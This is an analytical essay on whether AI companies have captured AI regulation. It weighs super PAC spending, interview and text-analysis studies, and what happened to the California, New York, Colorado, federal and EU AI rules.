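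*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) blames AI more directly. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favourable to the industry. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many Republicans who kept their seats also support the industry. If 80% of the Republicans in close races had such records, we would expect about 12 of 15 losers to have them by chance.

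### What voters think about AI

Polls show widespread unease about AI. In March 2026, 57% of voters told NBC News that its risks outweighed its benefits, and in September more than 75% of people in a CNN poll had fears or concerns about its growth. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area.

Under Peltzman's theory, public unease about AI should limit regulatory capture, but only if it affects how people vote. In a Blue Rose Research poll of more than 6,000 people on 39 issues, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th.

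Ballot measures are a better test of voters' views on the industry than elections for office, because voters decide a single question. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such measures in November. Local opposition was probably unusually strong in the places that held these votes, but the results still show that voters will act against the industry when they can vote on it directly.

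The super PACs seem to have understood this, since most of their advertisements avoided the subject. Fortune (2026) found that advertisements from crypto and AI groups in the March Illinois primaries only occasionally alluded to their industries, and instead promised to resist President Trump and support liberal policies. A candidate can therefore win with AI money, and know who paid for the advertisements, without voters considering AI policy.

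Public attention to data centres may do little for other kinds of AI regulation. People notice a large building nearby and a higher electricity bill, but they are much less likely to notice if Congress removes a requirement to report failed safety tests. AI companies could lose public fights over construction and still get the technical rules they want.

### Fear of being next

The money may have its greatest effect on politicians who never become targets. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PAC spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future warns legislators that it will attack them if they push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First promises to support them if they do.

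If the warning works, it costs almost nothing. A legislator who drops a bill to avoid an attack won't be attacked, so no spending appears in the records. Suppose a network can afford two campaigns as large as the one against Bores. (Leading the Future had about enough left after the election, just over $20 million.) If only two legislators sponsor a strict bill, the network can attack both. If 50 do, each has a 4% chance of being a target. The threat is most effective against the first few legislators to act, so many may wait for somebody else to go first.

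Legislators have had less reason to fear super PACs since November. White argues that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress came from this fear, and Brown's victory has damaged the super PACs' reputation. Some candidates used the AI industry's hostility to their advantage. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who wrote an AI transparency bill in Utah, campaigned against AI super PACs and won a state Senate race, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

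But a legislator in a close race may not want to risk an $8 million attack. Brown was a former senator with a national reputation, and few candidates could survive $64 million in opposition spending. The donors can also replace what they spent.

### Why the amounts prove so little

Spending and influence can rise together without one causing the other. Super PACs usually choose candidates who already agree with them, so a senator who takes AI money and then votes for the industry may have already planned to vote that way. Super PACs also send money to allies who are at risk of losing, which makes the money look less effective than it is. Graham received so much partly because the race was close.

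Higher spending can be a sign of weakness. The increase POGO found came as both parties grew more critical of AI, and an industry that had already captured Congress would have less need to lobby it. Low spending might mean that a company has little interest in a law or faces no opposition to its position.

The records support one part of the argument against waiting. AI companies and investors are spending much more on politics than they did in 2024, and they could afford to spend far more. This is good evidence of the deliberate effort in Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, but it doesn't show that the effort changed policy. To show that, a researcher would have to compare a company's requests with the final law, and American lobbying reports don't include the requests.

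## Interviews and text analyses of industry influence

Researchers have studied what AI companies ask for and how they argue for it by interviewing people who work on AI policy and analysing hearings, news articles and written comments to governments. These studies provide a good deal of evidence about which problems and arguments companies present to officials, but much less about whether the companies changed any law.

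### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four interviews were with experts based at European or British organisations. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed interviewees a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy, let them add to it, and asked which ones mattered most for AI. Two of the researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, and the other two settled any disagreements.

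Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. These counts don't measure how well each channel of influence works.

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider. For example, companies tell officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China, and hold workshops for them on which harms of AI matter most. One interviewee, a researcher in AI ethics, complained that attention to text and image generators leaves AI's uses in policing and warfare unexamined. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which can become the starting point for regulation. They also like to argue about technical details, which another interviewee compared to debating the military over its own statistics, where an outsider will usually lose.

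Advocacy includes private meetings, dinners and panel discussions. Elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and can make one position look like an industry consensus.

Academic capture often starts with a shortage of computing power. Universities can't afford enough to study the largest models, so researchers collaborate with companies and may choose projects that the companies find useful. Companies can also offer money and advisory posts to academics who already agree with them, without having to change anyone's mind. At a conference on fairness in AI, one interviewee asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many of them had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

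Companies practise information management by choosing what policymakers find out. Interviewees pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies publicise responsible uses of AI to suggest that regulation is unnecessary.

Interviews can reveal private conversations that no public record covers. But showing interviewees a list of channels of influence probably encouraged them to mention more channels, and no interviewee represented the companies. The interviews are also nearly three years old. Interviewees named donations and gifts as an important channel in only four of them, but that was before the AI super PACs.

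The finding about entry-blocking capture most needs repeating. Only three interviews discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought that developers weren't yet seeking rules to keep out rivals because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. Developers now earn billions of dollars, so that reason no longer applies. Another expert gave a reason that has held up better, which is that a company hardly needs a law to keep small competitors away when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

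### Arguments for waiting

Some of the agenda-setting concerns when to regulate. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the science of testing AI for dangers was immature, and that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had also described such tests as "nascent" and urged the government to put its effort into improving them.

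Yew and Judge see a convenient inconsistency in how companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, but too immature to support a law. The companies also fund outside research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more credible. Under this arrangement, lawmakers can always wait for better tests.

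The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because a company can replace a bad test in a week and a legislature can't. Some people outside the industry make the same case for patience, including Dickinson and, up to a point, Winter and Bullock. Yew and Judge don't argue that safety techniques fail to protect anyone. They chose their examples to illustrate an argument, so their paper can't show how common the tactic is. It would be a better sign of bad faith if a company kept asking for more evidence but never said how much would be enough.

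In August 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their models. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, interprets this as a sign that the government had agreed to follow the industry's expertise. It also notes that many technology companies were fighting even the narrow requirements of SB 1047. Such agreements can spread the industry's outlook, but they can also reduce its information advantage by letting officials test the models.

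Waiting can also mean delaying AI itself, and claims that nobody can stop AI bear on that option. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages of up to six lines by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies advance the nation's values and interests by building it.

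In the clearest example, OpenAI's Sam Altman said at the first hearing that the company hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Blumenthal also dismissed pausing AI development, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen." Legislators who start from that belief may never debate whether a pause would be a good idea.

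Other examples fit the theory less well. An NVIDIA executive told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing. The boldest claim about benefits, a value of at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Senators may have picked up their optimism from the companies, or both groups may share a general American enthusiasm for technology.

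Leach worked alone and doesn't report how often each belief appeared or how often senators challenged it. Leach also gives inconsistent figures for the witnesses, mentioning 21 people who testified but counting industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants. The hearings are better evidence of what senators and companies had in common than of who persuaded whom.

### Counting capture in news reports

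In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the methods companies use. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture, from bribery and private meetings to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that colleagues had found while looking for stories about regulation and influence and had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. A Google News search returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters articles with certain words in the title, such as "regulat", "antitrust" or the name of a large technology company, which left 683. They judged 181 of these relevant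 and credible from their titles, sampled 75, and replaced any that turned out not to cover AI regulation.

The forum articles contained more patterns than the Reuters articles, with an average of 3.2 each compared with 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. Every forum article contained at least one pattern, while 11 of the Reuters articles contained none.

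The most common patterns were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around the law, including apparent breaches of copyright, privacy, labour and competition rules. Birhane and colleagues also found companies claiming that regulation stifles innovation in 16 of the 100 articles and complaining about red tape in 15. Companies argued much less often that innovation should come first and regulation later, which is the argument closest to waiting to regulate.

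Counts like these can't give a rate of capture. To calculate one, a researcher would need a list of policy decisions and a way to tell which ones the industry had captured. One captured decision that led to 20 Reuters stories might produce 20 or more instances, while ten that no journalist noticed would produce none.

Many of the instances also fall outside Wei and colleagues' definition of capture. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law, but it isn't influencing policymakers. Birhane and colleagues also count lobbying that fails. They say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency, but these numbers can't establish that it is one.

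The patterns are also hard to recognise consistently. Two people read each article and, before comparing notes, chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44, and none of the same for 35. For example, one reader classified a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, but the other didn't. The team then limited that category to explicit threats. The readers discussed every disagreement and dropped the patterns they couldn't agree on, so the final count was done more carefully than the first. But a different pair of readers might have reached a different total.

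Reuters articles from around the French summit in early 2025 contained about three patterns each, compared with two in the earlier periods. The increase could mean that companies became more aggressive over time. It could also mean that Reuters became more interested in the subject, or that a summit held weeks after a change of American president produced more talk of deregulation.

### What companies put in writing

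American agencies normally have to invite public comments on proposed rules, and Wendy Wagner expected information overload to occur in that process. Only one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues raised information overload as a problem in AI policy.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence people supply in these comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments and copies from mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking it against about a hundred documents they had marked up by hand.

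A public comment of typical length from a business cited about four sources. In a comment of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses were also no more likely than civil society groups to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

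That is useful evidence against one form of the theory, but it doesn't rule out others. Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length, so they wouldn't detect a company that overwhelmed an agency by writing 200 pages. They also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put its technical material. And the most valuable thing a developer knows, such as how often its safeguards fail, may not be in any document it could cite, so a company that controls information by withholding it would cite few sources.

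Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, and more than twice as many government documents. Companies may be leaving the detailed legal argument to the associations. If so, looking only at company comments understates what the industry as a whole submits.

Tran and colleagues didn't test whether agencies followed the comments. They report that some earlier studies of other industries found that business has more influence on final rules than other groups do, while older ones found little sign of it. A study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies may mention a company's objection mainly to show a court that they considered it.

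The White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan drew 10,068 responses in early 2025, the largest collection of comments on AI policy. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to classify all of them by outlook and read 45 closely. Technology companies mostly wanted American leadership, faster innovation and light regulation, and some wanted federal rules to override state laws. Civil society groups put more weight on safety, civil liberties and copyright, and thought people would adopt AI widely only if they trusted it.

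The most advanced developers and the internet platforms tended to favour speed, though Anthropic was an exception and argued for safety. Older suppliers of business software more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. The contrast between companies and civil society is hard to interpret because the model was told to count every trade association as civil society, including any that lobbied for chip makers. The civil society group also included private individuals, governments, and large companies outside technology such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo.

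Carvão and colleagues finished their paper in June 2025, the month before the government published the plan, so they couldn't check whose requests it met. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, made part of that comparison. It found that the plan went further than commenters had suggested on speeding up permits for data centres and chip factories, partly by cutting environmental rules. Most commenters wanted government and business to work together, which the plan supported.

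A match between the plan and the industry's wishes would be weak evidence of influence, because the government had already chosen its direction. President Trump ordered the removal of barriers to American AI leadership in January 2025, before the White House asked for comments, so companies had good reason to send in proposals that fitted the order. They may have influenced the order itself, but a study of the later comments can't show that.

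### How much of the proof these methods supply

Interviews and documents are most useful for one step in Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which is showing what the industry sought. In 2021, for example, Google asked the EU to clarify that the AI Act wouldn't cover open-source software. Yew and Judge found this request in Google's published response to the draft law, so they didn't have to guess at the company's motive.

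The final Act exempted much open-source AI, which matches Google's request. This isn't enough to show capture, because universities and small developers also benefit from the exemption, it may be good policy, and legislators may have wanted it anyway. To show that Google made the difference, a researcher would need successive drafts of the law, the dates of Google's meetings with officials, and some idea of what the exemption's other supporters were asking for.

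The test also requires stating the public interest, which is harder than it seems. Wei and colleagues asked interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and heard 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, which is enough agreement to judge a rule that plainly lets a dangerous product through. That agreement doesn't help much when safety conflicts with innovation or competition, as it often does in AI policy. Birhane and colleagues cite surveys and mostly treat more regulation as what the public wants, but a general wish for stronger rules doesn't settle whether any particular rule is good.

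The evidence on causes is the weakest. Companies and officials use many of the same arguments, and experts who watch them closely think the companies are responsible for much of this overlap. I find this believable, since officials have few other ways to learn about the most advanced models. But the studies are not fully independent, and researchers who start from similar lists of tactics will tend to find similar tactics. Birhane and colleagues drew on Wei and colleagues' work when they made their list of patterns, and Yew and Judge also cite that work.

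These methods are also poor at finding cases where industry helped. Birhane and colleagues list lobbying as a pattern of capture whatever the lobbyist says, so a company that pointed out a real mistake in a draft law would add to the total. None of these studies tested whether industry input made a rule better or worse.

Some evidence hints that industry influence sometimes improves rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staff member, recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress both helpful information and points that suited the company. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which companies are often well placed to provide.

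## What happened to AI bills in the United States and the European Union

Researchers can check whether companies changed a law by comparing the text the companies opposed with the text that passed. Several recent AI rules allow this comparison, and the outcomes differ a lot. New York's governor replaced most of a safety law that the industry had fought. Much of the industry also wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted against it 99 to 1.

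Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with a definite statement of the public interest. For the safety bills, a reasonable statement is that governments should learn about a serious danger from an AI model early enough to prevent the harm. Evidence that early warnings do more harm than good would refute it. The public interest is harder to state when the dispute is over which level of government should regulate AI, or when it should do so.

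### California tries twice

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

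California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* attributes the veto to industry lobbying. But Newsom's objection may have been sincere, since Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare for much stronger regulation, also criticise the bill's cost threshold.

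The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, technology lobbyists told Wiener they disliked the early versions. Late amendments then cut the fines, narrowed the protection for whistleblowers and dropped the requirement for outside audits.

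Another late change to SB 53 limited when developers have to report stolen models. Under the final text, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if it leads to death or injury. The state would want to know about a theft immediately, because the thief can try to remove the model's safeguards against helping to build a biological weapon.

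Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell who asked for each amendment. Wiener didn't answer the Public Press's request for correspondence with the industry, and legislative officials refused to release it, citing an exemption in the state's open records law. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, but it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill.

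### New York's governor takes six months

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that industry groups, including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, had lobbied against it. But a New York governor can delay deciding on a bill until the end of the year and use the time to bargain over changes. Governor Kathy Hochul does this with about one bill in seven, more than any previous governor. This gave the bill's opponents another six months to lobby, with only one official to persuade.

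They asked Hochul to reject the bill. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in the state. In December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with the wording of California's SB 53. The sponsors negotiated a few improvements and accepted most of the rest. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, on the understanding that the legislature would pass the agreed changes early in 2026.

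The table compares the two versions, using details from Lapowsky and the Public Press.

| | As passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered by the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Theft of model weights | Developer must always report it | Developer must report it if it causes death or injury |
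| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days, and the sponsors presented it as a victory. But the 72 hours now usually start after somebody has been hurt. The exception is a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A company must first predict how bad the disaster would be to know that it has to report such a risk.

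The evidence that lobbying caused the change is stronger in New York than in California. State senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor who took part in the negotiations, said "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capitalists). The super PAC network Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking the other sponsor, Alex Bores, while Hochul was deciding. A source who had seen Hochul's changes told Lapowsky that the super PAC had probably scared her, but called this view a gut reaction.

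There are other explanations. Hochul wrote that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). President Trump was also about to sign an order against state AI laws, so Hochul may have thought that a law matching California's would be easier to defend. A spokesperson denied that campaign donations had any influence. Supporters of the bill had also raised money for Hochul, including nearly $250,000 at one event that Bores co-hosted.

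The final text also wasn't what every company wanted. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the local industry association, preferred some of the original RAISE wording to California's, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the association had asked. Officials who expect industry anger may concede more than anyone requested. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment with California as a way to reduce the "patchwork" of state laws.

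The cost of compliance for small firms only partly explains the new revenue threshold. A start-up with little income is now exempt from the main duties, but a company that can spend $100 million on computing power isn't small by ordinary standards. Compliance costs also don't explain the weaker rule on stolen models, since reporting a theft costs almost nothing.

As of December 2026, the RAISE Act has not taken effect. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. New York opened a registration website for large developers in November. The incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), so outsiders may find it hard to check how the regulator responds.

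The industry's success may not last. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a new proposal that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power companies use. Illinois has passed its own AI safety law, which takes effect in 2027.

### Attempts to override state laws

If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, companies would no longer have to comply with SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Some technology companies had asked the White House for federal preemption that spring, in their comments on the AI Action Plan. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill. Many Republicans who wanted less regulation of AI still didn't want Congress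 to override their own states' laws on children's safety and fake images of artists.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute after that point.

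Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. A department official said the law forced companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being.

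Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed, mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have helped weaken the law without succeeding in court, but the state might have weakened it anyway, because Polis had signed the original with public reservations and the legislature had already postponed it once. The worry about small firms also applies more to Colorado's original law than to New York's, because Colorado's covered ordinary employers and lenders that used AI.

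Minnesota kept its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, despite a lawsuit that xAI filed in July 2026 with the Justice Department's support. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed before asking, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge didn't need to decide whether the ban violated free speech, and xAI has appealed.

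In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to do this. By late November no court had ruled on the commission's theory.

Congress has moved toward narrower preemption. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents. It would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate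 the people who use AI.

Congress hasn't passed the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) noted in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a full House vote. In November Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act override only state laws weaker than its own. Companies would have to follow the federal rules everywhere and stricter rules in some states, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2025 moratorium would have given them. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes this version more likely to advance.

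Supporters of preemption say that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Conflicting state laws could plausibly slow companies, but this concern is weaker for SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, which are so similar that a company can comply with both using much the same documents. Competition with China is also little reason to prefer federal rules to state ones, since one strict federal law could slow companies more than 50 mild state laws.

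### One senator's objection

On 29 September 2026 the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

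Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that a federal law had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that the United States was in a race with China. He warned Congress not to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and said he was still working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a separate bill about catastrophic risks.

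The complaint about haste has some merit, because Warner's bill didn't yet have a number and unanimous consent would have skipped the usual debate and amendments. But talks on a bipartisan alternative had already stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Warner said every senator he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act.

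The failure of Warner's bill suited companies that prefer voluntary rules, and several of their chief executives were at the White House that day to sign voluntary commitments. But Cruz has opposed strict AI rules for years, and nothing in the public account of the objection shows that a company asked for it. We also can't tell from one objection how the Senate would have voted. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for compulsory testing in a newspaper article the same day, so support for it isn't confined to Democrats.

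Warner has promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). No federal law currently requires developers to let the government examine a model before they release it.

### The European code and the delay

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have had to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

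OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way.

Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers got better access to the drafters than anyone else. Even if that's true, the companies didn't get everything they wanted. The code calls for developers of the most powerful models to bring in outside evaluators in many cases, which is similar to the requirement that California dropped from SB 53.

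Companies had more success delaying other parts of the Act. Its rules for "high-risk" AI cover systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission said there would be no pause, but in November it proposed one as part of a package of changes known as the digital omnibus.

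The Commission proposed to delay the duties for these systems by up to 16 months, to December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, would get a one-year delay, to August 2028. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed to make these dates fixed. The delay doesn't apply to the duties for general-purpose models, so it mostly helps companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, many of them European.

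The main rival explanation for the delay is that Europe wasn't ready to apply the Act. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but the standards bodies had fallen far behind schedule. Some governments had also asked for more time, and many European politicians feared that the Act would hold back local firms in a field where, as CFG points out, most frontier work happens elsewhere. A legislature with no interest in pleasing companies might still have postponed rules that nobody knew how to follow, but it would have had less reason to delay the parts that didn't depend on the standards.

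### Applying the test for capture

The next table applies Carpenter and Moss's three conditions to each case.

| Case | Is the public interest definite? | Did policy move away from it and toward the industry? | Did the industry seek this and plausibly cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto | Yes | Yes | Sought it; cause uncertain |
| SB 53 amendments | Yes | Yes | Sought weaker rules; records are secret |
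| RAISE Act rewrite | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Moratorium on state laws | Disputed | No, the Senate removed it | Sought it and failed |
| Executive order and Colorado | Disputed | Toward the industry, yes | Partly; Colorado already had doubts |
| Warner's bill | Yes | No existing rule to weaken | Not shown |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Unclear | Took part; effect unclear |
| EU delay | Partly | Yes, for up to 16 months | Sought it; late standards may explain it |

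The RAISE Act comes closest to meeting all three conditions, especially its rule on stolen models. The original and final texts are both public, the change delays a warning that could prevent harm, and one negotiator has described the pressure. Hochul might still have copied California's law without lobbying. Records of the governor's meetings and successive drafts would help to settle this.

Carpenter and Moss also ask whether policy repeatedly turned away from the public interest. California and New York adopted the same weak rule on stolen models within a few months of each other, but New York copied its text from California, so the two laws are not independent evidence of a pattern. If lobbyists caused the change in California, that one success may have been enough to produce the weak rule in both states.

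Delay helped the industry more when it could lobby a single governor than in Congress, where more people had to agree and AI had become a bigger public worry. In New York, the industry lost in the legislature in June but got most of what it wanted by December, after a delay that had nothing to do with learning more about AI. In California, a year's delay between SB 1047 and SB 53 produced a weaker law. In Congress, however, the proposals became stricter. The House passed a moratorium with no safety rules attached in 2025, but by late 2026 its members were discussing compulsory audits that states could add to.

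### The charge against companies that want rules

In September 2026 the loudest accusations of capture concerned companies that were asking for regulation. In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the major AI companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices to confirm it. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator, and asked Congress to require transparency and outside audits. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day.

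American antitrust law is an obstacle to this plan, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be acting as a cartel. Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the discussions. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting the law suspended so that they could form a cartel, and called the plan a possible "bid for regulatory capture". In his sentence about antitrust, Amodei asked for the government's involvement, which is less than suspending the law. That involvement could still protect the companies from a lawsuit.

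The columnist Erick Erickson made a longer case in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He argued that an audit costs about the same whatever a company's size, so a large company can absorb it and a start-up can't. Legal liability for harm, which the essay doesn't mention, would in his view cost Anthropic more because it grows with what a product does. Erickson also argued that Meta had the most to lose, because its open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones and it would catch up unless the government stopped it.

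Erickson also worried about independence. Some of Anthropic's early investors also fund groups that campaign for AI safety, and Erickson expected a new agency to take its experts from those groups. METR would then be checking a company that shared some of its funders. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, and a government could respond by choosing evaluators with different funders. But shared funders don't prove that an evaluator would be lenient, and some of the same groups have supported rules that Anthropic wanted to soften.

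Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the term "regulatory capture". Carney argues that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it created them, and calls the result "regulatory robbery". This distinction doesn't matter under Wei and colleagues' definition, because a harmful rule can count as capture even if the companies proposed it.

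Amodei had answered a similar accusation from Sacks in October 2025. He said that Anthropic would gain nothing by hurting start-ups, because it sells its models to thousands of them, and that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. The exemption is a strong reply to the point about audits. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company just above the threshold and 0.05% of the revenue of one earning $10 billion, while a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. Medium-sized companies would have the most reason to complain.

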